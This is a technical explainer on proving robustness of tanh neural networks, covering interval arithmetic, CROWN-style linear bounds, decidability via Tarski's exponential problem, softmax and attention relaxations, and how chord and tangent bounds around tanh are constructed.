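# Verifying neural networks with tanh activations: linear bounds and how their looseness grows with depth

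## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why does the proof need bounds on every neuron?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in some region. The standard problem is to determine whether an image classifier that labels a picture correctly, say as a handwritten 7, keeps that label when each pixel becomes lighter or darker by at most some small amount ε. The altered pictures form a box around the original, and the network is robust on that box if it assigns the same class to every picture in it. Much of the field developed around networks built from ReLU, a function with two straight pieces. Networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, are less convenient to verify. A verifier usually encloses each curve between two straight lines and carries those lines through the network, and the gaps between the lines and the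 curves accumulate with each layer.

Testing cannot settle the question because the box holds too many pictures to try. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only its lowest or highest permitted value, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or roughly 10²³⁶, and the network might still fail somewhere between those extremes. A large random sample can also miss the worst errors. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to solve an equation that describes, among other things, how contaminants spread in groundwater. The residual is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. The largest residual found was 0.0011 with ten thousand sampled points and 21.09 with a million.

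A better search, the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, uses the gradient. It starts at a point in the box, repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most lowers the correct class's lead, and moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. If it finds a picture that the network mislabels, that picture is a counterexample and the property is false. If it finds none, the property may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample.

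### Networks, activation functions and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Write h₀ = x for the input. Each layer k forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then bends them:

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  hₖ = σ(zₖ)

Here Wₖ is a matrix of weights and bₖ is a vector of biases, both fixed after training, and σ is the activation function. Each entry of zₖ is one neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters σ. The last layer, layer m, usually has no activation function, so its output is f(x) = zₘ, a list of scores with one per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label.

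Without σ the layers would collapse into a single linear formula, and a proof would take one line of arithmetic. The difficulty therefore comes from the nonlinear functions, of which three matter here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)
- softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, with slope 1 at the origin and slope near zero far from it. Softmax differs from both because each of its outputs depends on the whole list of inputs. It turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. At the end of a classifier, it converts scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a verifier can leave it out. Transformers also apply softmax in the middle of the network, where it needs bounds like any other nonlinearity.

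Let t be the true class and r a rival. The margin is the difference fₜ(x) − fᵣ(x), and the network is robust on the box exactly when the margin over every rival is positive at every point in it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) states the problem as proving that the smallest margin over all rivals exceeds zero for every x within ε of the original x₀. Robustness is the most common example, but the same methods can prove any linear inequality between outputs over a box of inputs. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in this general form.

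### What "proved" and "unknown" mean

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one.

Soundness separates a verifier from a thorough tester. The rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, award 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong result. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and numerical optimization. The points it checks can show only part of the true range, so it can miss a violation just outside that part. The tool's own description calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound".

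The mathematics of verification concerns real numbers, but computers run networks in finite precision, so the two can disagree close to the boundary of a property. In 2026 the competition's organizers accepted a counterexample as fully correct only if it met the specification exactly when run in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose outputs met the specification only to within 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also uses finite precision.

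Complete verifiers can be slow. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for a single example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Most practical tools therefore begin with an incomplete method, which computes a provable lower bound on the smallest margin in the box. If the bound is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the box, and the verifier returns "proved". Otherwise it returns "unknown".

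A verifier may return "unknown" even when the network is robust. Suppose the smallest margin in the box is 0.1 and the computed lower bound is −0.5. The bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove that the margin is always positive. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, first runs a PGD attack and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it attempts a proof with linear bounds of the kind described below, and returns "unknown" if the proof fails.

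An attack and a verifier can both fail on many of the same images. Shi and colleagues tested 100 images on a tanh network for MNIST, with six layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.006. The PGD results left at most 94 images that any sound verifier could prove, and no method in their comparison proved more than 65. For the remaining 29, their verifier found no proof and PGD found no counterexample. Another way to measure the gap is to compare radii. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier proves that the label does not change. The true radius is at least this large, and a successful attack gives an upper bound on it. For ReLU networks on two standard image collections, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the upper bound from PGD was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius.

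### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get a sound lower bound is to push ranges through the network. Suppose each output hⱼ of one layer lies somewhere in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The next layer's weighted sum is smallest when every hⱼ with a positive weight sits at the bottom of its range and every hⱼ with a negative weight sits at the top. Split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. Then the new pre-activations lie between

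W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  W⁺u + W⁻l + b

This is the interval arithmetic rule for an affine layer (weighted sums plus biases). Because tanh is increasing, a pre-activation in [l, u] gives an output in [tanh(l), tanh(u)]. One pass from input to output therefore bounds every neuron. A range proven for a neuron's pre-activation over the whole input box is called a pre-activation interval or, in many papers, an intermediate bound.

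In the first layer the rule is exact, because the pixels really do vary independently within the box. Deeper down it is not, because neurons that share inputs cannot all take their worst values at once. A toy network makes the loss visible. Let there be two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and two neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Let the margin be

tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) + 1

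Both pre-activations range over [−1, 1], so both tanh values range over about [−0.762, 0.762], and interval arithmetic gives the margin a lower bound of 1 − 2·tanh(1) ≈ −0.523. Because this bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it assumes z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1 at the same input, which is impossible: z₁ = −1 requires both inputs to be −0.5, and then z₂ = 0. The margin's actual minimum is 1 − 2·tanh(0.5), about 0.076, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.5, so the toy network is robust even though interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

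### Back-substitution

The remedy is to carry formulas backwards through the network rather than ranges forwards, so that shared inputs have a chance to cancel. Zhang and colleagues gave the method its general form in 2018, under the name CROWN. It rests on a linear relaxation of each activation, which is a pair of straight lines, one below the curve and one above it:

p·z + q ≤ tanh(z) ≤ P·z + Q  for every z in [l, u]

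Choosing the slopes p and P and the intercepts q and Q for a tanh curve is a separate topic, so here we assume that every neuron already has its two lines. We can then compute a lower bound on the margin as follows.

1. Write the margin in terms of the last hidden layer: a·hₘ₋₁ + c. The coefficients a are the true class's row of Wₘ minus the rival's row, and c is the difference of their biases. It pays to bound this difference as one quantity. Bounding the two scores separately and subtracting would assume a worst case for each, and the two worst cases need not occur at the same input.

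2. Replace each activation by one of its lines. Where the coefficient aⱼ is positive, use the lower line, since aⱼ·tanh(zⱼ) ≥ aⱼ(pⱼzⱼ + qⱼ). Where aⱼ is negative, use the upper line: multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so aⱼ·tanh(zⱼ) ≥ aⱼ(Pⱼzⱼ + Qⱼ). The result is a linear lower bound in terms of the pre-activations zₘ₋₁.

3. Substitute zₘ₋₁ = Wₘ₋₁hₘ₋₂ + bₘ₋₁ and collect terms. This step loses nothing, because it is an equation. The bound now has the same shape as in step 1, one layer nearer the input.

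4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains. What is left is a single linear bound, A·x + c, which lies below the margin for every x in the box. (The constant c has of course changed along the way, as each step adds its own intercepts and biases.)

5. Find the smallest value of that bound over the box. Every pixel i can move by ε against the sign of its coefficient, and the move costs ε|Aᵢ|. The minimum is therefore

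A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an upper bound, the two lines swap roles in step 2 and the ε term changes sign. If the input region is a ball in some other norm, only the norm of A changes.

On the toy network, the lines 0.82z − 0.06 and 0.82z + 0.06 enclose tanh on [−1, 1]. The first neuron has coefficient +1 and takes the lower line; the second has coefficient −1 and takes the upper line. So the margin is at least

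(0.82z₁ − 0.06) − (0.82z₂ + 0.06) + 1 = 0.82(z₁ − z₂) + 0.88

Since z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, x₁ cancels and the bound becomes 1.64x₂ + 0.88. Its smallest value is 0.06, at x₂ = −0.5. Because this is positive, the property is proved. The value is less than 0.02 below the true minimum of 0.076, while the bound from interval arithmetic was 0.6 below it.

One could instead give all the line inequalities to a general-purpose linear programming solver, but Kern and colleagues note that back-substitution gives the same bound under mild conditions and is much faster. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are exact. Only step 2 introduces looseness, and the amount depends on how closely the lines follow the curve over the interval.

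### Why every neuron needs an interval first

The two lines in the toy example are valid bounds only on [−1, 1]. At z = −2 the upper line has fallen to −1.58, while tanh(−2) is about −0.96, so the line is below the curve and a proof that used it there would be unsound. No sloped line can bound tanh everywhere, because it eventually drops below tanh on one side and rises above it on the other. The only lines valid for all z are horizontal, and the tightest of those are at −1 and 1. A useful pair of lines therefore requires a finite pre-activation interval.

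This is why proving a statement about the output alone requires bounds on every neuron inside the network, or at least on every neuron that affects the output. The standard method treats each hidden neuron as though it were an output. To bound a pre-activation in layer k, a verifier starts from that neuron's weighted sum and back-substitutes to the input, once for the lower end of the interval and once for the upper. This requires lines for layers 1 to k − 1, and those lines need their own intervals, so the verifier has to work forward from the first layer. Interval arithmetic gives the first layer's intervals exactly, those intervals determine the first layer's lines, and the verifier uses those lines to compute the second layer's intervals, continuing this way up to the margin.

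Bounding the neurons in layer k requires a pass back through about k layers, so a network of m layers requires 1 + 2 + … + m layer steps, or m(m + 1)/2. Doubling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the work, from 55 steps for ten layers to 210 for twenty. If every layer has n neurons, each step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations, and Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(m²n³). This is still much less computation than an exact method needs. In 2018 their implementation handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

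Finding the certified radius takes several such rounds. The formula in step 5 is not linear in ε, despite its form, because a larger box widens the intervals, which changes the lines that determine A and c. Zhang and colleagues therefore can't solve for the largest safe ε directly, so they search by bisection. They pick an ε, recompute every interval from the first layer up, check whether the margin's lower bound is positive, and adjust ε accordingly.

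A verifier can reduce computation by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers' intervals and back-substitution only for the final bound. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to depth. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) do this within the neural controllers they analyze in *Closing the Loop*. The resulting intervals are wider, which makes the bounding lines looser, and this looseness carries into later layers.

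### Where tanh networks meet verifiers

The procedure isn't specific to tanh, but a verifier can hardly avoid tanh in several settings. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step while maintaining a memory, contain tanh, the related sigmoid function, and products of the two. Shi and colleagues verify LSTM image classifiers. Some controllers also use tanh. Akinwande and colleagues include a spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, which must keep the craft under a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Four of the six tools they ran were inconclusive, and the other two do not accept tanh. Tanh also appears in networks that solve physical equations, such as those that Eiras and colleagues certify. These equations often involve second derivatives, and Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification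 for Neural Operators*, choose tanh over ReLU because ReLU has no second derivative at the origin. Competition benchmarks reflect little of this use. The winning verifier of 2026, α,β-CROWN, supports tanh, but Ladner and colleagues' overview of the benchmark networks lists ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and trigonometric functions, and not tanh.

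## Why is tanh harder to verify than ReLU, and is it harder than softmax?

ReLU is easier to verify than tanh because it consists of two straight pieces. Take a neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Either way, it is linear on the whole interval, so the neuron adds no error during back-substitution. It adds error only when l < 0 < u. The best upper line is then the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. The verifier can remove even this error by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly linear in each.

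Tanh is not linear on any interval, however short, so linear bounds on a tanh neuron have some error whenever its pre-activation can vary. Splitting the pre-activation's interval reduces the error in each part but does not eliminate it.

A tanh neuron can contribute less error than a ReLU neuron. On [−1, 1], the lines 0.82z ± 0.06 from the toy network are 0.12 apart, while the closest parallel lines around ReLU, 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, are 0.5 apart. On [3, 4], tanh is almost flat, so a gap of about 0.001 is enough. The gap for tanh never needs to exceed 2, because the horizontal lines at −1 and 1 always bound it, whereas the gap for ReLU can grow without limit as the interval widens. ReLU's advantage is that splitting the problem into a finite list of cases reduces the error to exactly zero.

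The gap between the linear bounds on tanh shrinks with the square of the interval's width. On an interval of width w that does not straddle zero, the chord and the tangent parallel to it are at most Mw²/8 apart, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative there. The second derivative of tanh is −2·tanh(z)·(1 − tanh²(z)), which never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, so the gap is at most about 0.096w². Splitting [−1, 1] at zero reduces the gap from 0.12 to 0.082. Halving [0, 1] reduces it further, to 0.014 on the left half and 0.023 on the right. Splitting [−1, 1] into twenty parts of width 0.1 brings the gap below 0.001 everywhere. But if ten neurons each have twenty parts, there are 20¹⁰ combinations to check, or about ten trillion. Ten ReLU neurons have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and splitting them leaves no error. Tools that split tanh neurons must therefore choose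 carefully which ones to split.

Tanh is also harder to bound because it is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On a convex stretch, the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it, while on a concave stretch the reverse is true. If the interval contains zero, the chord may cross the curve. For example, on [−1, 1] the chord is above tanh on the left half and below it on the right half, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. ReLU is convex everywhere, so its chord is always an upper bound. A verifier for tanh has to construct its bounds differently on different intervals.

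Exact methods for ReLU also depend on the two pieces. Mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers, can express y = ReLU(z) on an interval with l < 0 < u through one extra variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. A solver that works through the values of a for every such neuron finds the true minimum of the margin. No finite set of linear constraints and integer variables reproduces tanh exactly. Enclosing the curve in a chain of thin strips and letting the solver choose among them is sound, but the solver then minimizes the margin over the strips instead of the curve, so a negative minimum may be an artefact of the strips' thickness.

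### Decidability and Tarski's problem

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the question of whether any algorithm can always settle verification queries for tanh networks to an open problem in mathematical logic. In its formulation, a verification query is the question of whether some input x, together with the network's output on x, satisfies a given property. For robustness, the property describes a violation, so the network is robust if no such x exists. The weights are rational numbers, and the activation functions are the exact mathematical functions.

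Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier can always solve the problem by going through every combination of active and inactive neurons and solving a linear program for each.

For smooth activations such as tanh, the difficulty comes from the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, order, logical connectives and quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). He then asked whether this is still true when statements can also contain eˣ, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

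Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer. Sigmoid is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and NLReLU is ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

One half of the proof is short. A network is a list of equations, and each equation y = tanh(x) can be rewritten as

(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)·y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ

which belongs to Tarski's language. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore verify tanh networks as well.

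The converse requires building multiplication and the exponential out of activation functions. The trick is a cancellation of logarithms. For any x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)

A query can express an inverse such as σ⁻¹(x) as a number a with σ(a) = x. With logarithms, it can express the product c = a·b of two positive numbers as ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b), and separate cases cover zero and negative numbers. Products and logarithms give the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for deciding statements with this bounded function would yield one for the full exponential.

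The converse of the theorem uses NLReLU, which is the only function it needs that a tanh network lacks, since sigmoid is just a rescaled tanh. Isac and colleagues leave removing NLReLU to future work. For networks that contain only tanh, or tanh and ReLU, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not settle whether it is. The theorem also covers far more general queries than robustness on a box, since inputs may be any real numbers and the property may combine linear constraints with "and", "or" and "not". Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

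Tarski's question still appears to be open at the end of 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Under that conjecture, if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are linked by no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. It would imply, for instance, that no such equation links e and π. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, prove the same conditional result in a different way. Assuming the conjecture, they give explicit axioms that settle every statement in Tarski's language, so an algorithm could in principle list proofs until it found one of the statement or its negation. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists decidability as a conjecture of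 Tarski's. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still took Schanuel's conjecture as an unproved assumption.

All this has limited importance for practical verification, because a verifier can eventually settle any case where the smallest margin on the input box is not exactly zero. If the smallest margin is 0.01, even interval arithmetic will prove that the margin is positive once the verifier cuts the box into small enough pieces. If the smallest margin is −0.01, a whole neighbourhood of inputs violates the property, and a fine enough grid will hit one of them. The practical problem is how long these searches take, which is also a problem for ReLU networks.

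In complexity terms, tanh is harder to verify than ReLU only when the answer must be exact. Isac and colleagues cite a result that covers all activation functions of bounded slope, including ReLU and tanh. For these functions, deciding whether a network's output can reach zero is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a small tolerance. They add that any combination of linear constraints on the outputs can be reduced to this question by adding a few neurons. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least zero exactly when a and b both are.

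### Tanh and sigmoid

The claim that sigmoid is a rescaled tanh rests on an identity:

tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1

To check it, write 2σ(2x) − 1 as 2/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1 = (1 − e⁻²ˣ)/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) and multiply top and bottom by eˣ. It follows that any tanh layer can be turned into a sigmoid layer without changing what the network computes. If the next layer computes W·tanh(z) + b, then

W·tanh(z) + b = 2W·σ(2z) + (b − W·1)

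where 1 is a vector of ones. So one doubles the weights and biases that produce z, doubles the weights that follow, and adjusts the following bias. Bounding lines convert in the same way. A pair of lines around σ on [2l, 2u] becomes a pair around tanh on [l, u], and back-substitution gives the same final bound from either. As a mathematical object to verify, neither function is harder than the other.

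Comparisons that keep the weights fixed can make tanh look harder to verify than sigmoid. The steepest slope of tanh is 1 and that of sigmoid is 1/4, both at the origin, so a narrow range of pre-activations around zero keeps almost its full width through tanh but shrinks to about a quarter through sigmoid. Linear bounds also fit sigmoid more closely. On [−1, 1], the best parallel lines around sigmoid are about 0.01 apart, compared with 0.12 for tanh. Replacing tanh with sigmoid without changing the weights therefore improves the bounds, but the network then computes a different, flatter function. If networks of each kind are trained separately and the sigmoid one is easier to verify, the difference comes from the weights that training produced.

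### Softmax at the end of a classifier

Whether tanh is harder to verify than softmax depends on where the network uses softmax. A softmax at the end of a classifier is nearly always easier, because it keeps the order of the scores and the verifier can leave it out.

Verification has to include softmax when the property concerns the probabilities themselves. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the score difference, so "the probability of class 1 stays above 0.9" means that the difference stays above ln 9, or about 2.2, which is another linear condition. With more classes, the condition involves a sum of exponentials. An ensemble that averages the probabilities from several networks needs softmax even for its predicted label, because the average depends on each network's confidence. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat such cases in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with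 Applications to Robustness Verification* and note that most earlier work analysed only the scores.

### Softmax inside attention

In a transformer, softmax is in the middle of the network and no such shortcut is available. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. The attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. Raising one score therefore lowers the weight of every other token, whereas a tanh neuron's output depends only on its own pre-activation.

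The scores are awkward to bound before softmax even comes in. A product q·k of two varying numbers is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between planes. If q lies in [q₁, q₂] and k in [k₁, k₂], then (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives an upper plane:

q·k ≤ k₂·q + q₁·k − q₁·k₂

A symmetric argument gives another plane, k₁·q + q₂·k − q₂·k₁. Neither plane is better everywhere, and the smaller of the two at each point does not form a plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write this minimum with a ReLU and then apply the usual linear bounds for ReLU. Across ten sentiment-analysis transformers, the method gave tighter results than the earlier single-plane bounds on most tasks, though it took somewhat longer.

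For the softmax itself, the approach that Wei and colleagues set out to improve works in two stages. Write the first output as

p₁ = 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − x₁))

with the sum running over the other inputs. The verifier encloses each exponential between a chord and a tangent, then encloses the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and so pays for two relaxations in succession. Wei and colleagues keep the curves wherever their shape permits. A convex optimizer, which can minimize reliably over bowl-shaped regions, does not need straight bounds. It needs a lower bound that is convex and an upper bound that is concave. The reciprocal is convex, for example, so it can serve as its own lower bound, and only the exponentials inside it need chords.

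Their other construction starts from ln(p₁), which is the negative of a convex function, the log-sum-exp ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − x₁)). For an upper bound, the verifier can therefore use ln(p₁) exactly and needs only one chord, for the exponential that turns ln(p₁) back into p₁. They prove that this upper bound is always at least as tight as the one from the reciprocal, which is in turn at least as tight as the linear one. They prove the same order for lower bounds when softmax has two inputs. With more inputs the order can fail, though it seldom did in their numerical tests, and in some regimes the average gap of the logarithmic lower bound was smaller by a factor of three or more.

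With two inputs all these bounds can be compared with lines around a sigmoid, because the function is the same. Let the difference between the two scores range over [−2, 2]. When the scores are equal, the true output is 0.5, and the formulas give the following bounds at that point:

| Construction | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds through exponential and reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
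| Convex and concave bounds through exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex and concave bounds through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Two lines around the sigmoid | 0.470 | 0.530 |

The last row rescales the lines 0.82z ± 0.06 that the toy network used for tanh. These straight lines enclose the function far more closely at this point than the curved bounds do, so much of the looseness of softmax relaxations comes from splitting the function into parts and relaxing each one. Tanh doesn't need to be split because it depends on a single number. Softmax with three or more inputs has no single curve that lines can bound as directly.

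### Solving the softmax step exactly

When back-substitution reaches an attention row, the verifier needs only a lower bound on one weighted sum of the softmax outputs, with fixed coefficients c₁, …, c_K, rather than bounds on each output. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this sum when each score is known only to lie in an interval.

Substitute yⱼ = exp(sⱼ) for each score sⱼ. The quantity to minimize becomes a ratio of two linear expressions:

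(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

When every y except yᵢ is fixed, the ratio takes the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D collect the fixed terms. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)². The numerator of the derivative does not contain yᵢ, so the ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant as yᵢ moves across its interval, and it reaches its minimum at an endpoint. Repeating the argument for each coordinate shows that the ratio reaches its minimum over the box of scores at a corner.

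A box with K scores has 2^K corners, too many to check for a long input, but only K + 1 of them need checking. The ratio is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it falls when coefficients below the average get more weight or those above it get less. At the minimum, every score whose coefficient is below the average is therefore at the top of its interval, and every score whose coefficient is above the average is at the bottom. If the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, the minimizing corner has its first m scores at the top and the rest at the bottom, for some m from 0 to K. Sorting takes on the order of K log K operations, and running totals then give the ratio at each candidate corner in a constant number of steps.

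For example, if three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and each score ranges over [−1, 1], the four candidates have the values 1.333, 0.426, 0.658 and 1.333. The minimum is 0.426, which occurs when the first score is 1 and the other two are −1.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this step into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 tokens and ε = 0.03, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new verifier certified 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. On all ten digits, the gains were much smaller in absolute terms. With 16 tokens, the rate rose from 3.3% to 12.9% at ε = 0.02, and from 0.1% to 1.2% at ε = 0.03. On one group of small attention blocks, the new verifier certified 62.5% of the cases in less than a tenth of a second each, while a branch-and-bound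 verifier allowed ten minutes per case certified 50.0%. These models all have a single attention block, so we can infer little about deep transformers from these results.

### Exact on the box, loose on the network

The corresponding problem for tanh is even easier. Suppose the verifier must minimize a₁·tanh(z₁) + … + aₙ·tanh(zₙ) given only an interval for each zⱼ. Each term depends only on its own zⱼ, so the verifier can minimize it separately at an end of that interval. Interval arithmetic already computes this minimum exactly.

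An exact solution over the box can still be much worse than an approximate one that keeps the correlations. On the toy network, the exact solution failed to prove the property because the box ignores the shared inputs. Back-substitution proved it, even though its lines are inexact for every neuron.

Verifying softmax loses information in the same way. Suppose two scores always equal each other and both range over [−1, 1]. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both weights are one half for every input. But the box of scores also allows the first score to be −1 while the second is 1, which makes the first weight only 0.119. Bounding the softmax function more tightly cannot fix this. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better than theirs if it uses only the coefficients and the separate intervals. They attribute the remaining looseness to information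 the verifier discards beforehand: how the scores vary together, how they vary with the values, and whether different rows can reach their worst cases at the same input. For models with further layers after the attention, they also compute the ordinary CROWN bound, which keeps some of this information, and take the better of the two bounds for each rival class. On pictures of clothing at ε = 0.02, this raised the certified share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0%, for a model that classified 70.8% correctly.

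Within a network, softmax is at least as hard to verify as tanh, because it contains tanh as a special case. When a two-input softmax receives z and −z, its first output is σ(2z), which equals (1 + tanh(z))/2. A general method for verifying networks with internal softmax layers could therefore also verify tanh networks rewritten in this form. Attention is even harder in practice, since it couples many tokens and multiplies varying quantities both before and after the softmax. A softmax at the end of a classifier is easier to handle than tanh when only the predicted label matters, because the verifier can ignore it, while every tanh neuron in the earlier layers still needs two bounding lines.

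## How are the two lines around a tanh curve constructed?

A verifier constructs both lines for a neuron from its pre-activation interval [l, u] alone. The construction depends on how the slope of tanh, s(z) = 1 − tanh²(z), varies along the interval. This slope rises to 1 at zero, where the curve turns from convex to concave, and then falls. (If l = u, the output is the constant tanh(l) and there is nothing to construct.)

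Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a program needs only a routine for upper lines. If U(z) is an upper line on the mirrored interval [−u, −l], then −U(−z) is a lower line on [l, u]. The proofs below cover upper lines, and the same reflection turns each into a proof for lower lines.

### Three slopes decide the case

The first candidate is the chord, whose slope is

k = (tanh u − tanh l) / (u − l)

The chord is a valid upper line exactly when k ≤ s(u), meaning the curve is at least as steep as the chord at the right endpoint. To prove this, let g(z) be tanh(z) minus the chord, which is zero at both endpoints. If k > s(u), then g has negative slope at u, so it is positive just to the left of u and the chord is below the curve there. Now suppose k ≤ s(u). If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex on the whole interval, so the chord lies above it. The case l ≥ 0 is impossible, because the curve is then concave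 and less steep than the chord at u. That leaves l < 0 < u. Between 0 and u, the slope of g decreases but stays at least zero, so g increases to g(u) = 0 and is at most zero before that. Between l and 0, g is convex and is at most zero at both ends, so it is at most zero in between.

By reflection, the chord is a valid lower line exactly when k ≤ s(l). Both conditions cannot hold together. The chord slope k is the average of s over the interval, and since s rises and then falls, its smallest value is at an endpoint. An average exceeds the smallest value, so at least one endpoint slope is below k. Three cases remain:

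1. s(l) < k ≤ s(u). The chord is the upper line, and the lower line has to be a tangent.
2. s(u) < k ≤ s(l). The chord is the lower line, and the upper line has to be a tangent.
3. s(l) < k and s(u) < k. The chord crosses the curve, and both lines have to be tangents.

Every interval to the left of zero belongs to case 1 and every interval to the right of zero to case 2, but an interval that straddles zero can belong to any of the cases. On [−3, 0.5], for example, the chord slope is 0.416 and the curve's slope at 0.5 is 0.786, so the chord is still a valid upper line. Wu and Zhang's *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* sorts intervals by these slopes, but its strict inequalities leave out ties. In a tie, the chord is tangent to the curve at an endpoint and remains valid, so a program can assign ties as above.

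Where the chord is a valid bound, no other line on that side of the curve is tighter. Any upper line must be at or above the curve at both endpoints, where the chord meets the curve, so it is at or above the chord everywhere between them.

### Where a tangent may touch

When the chord fails as an upper line, the verifier uses a tangent. The tangent at d is

T(z) = tanh(d) + s(d)·(z − d)

The tangent line T at a point d ≥ 0 in the interval is a sound upper bound exactly when T(l) ≥ tanh(l), where l is the left endpoint. For z ≥ 0, tanh is concave, so the tangent is never below the curve. If l < 0, the difference tanh(z) − T(z) is convex on [l, 0]. This difference is at most zero at both ends of [l, 0], so it is at most zero between them. If l ≥ 0, concavity alone guarantees that the bound is sound, and any point of the interval can be the tangent point.

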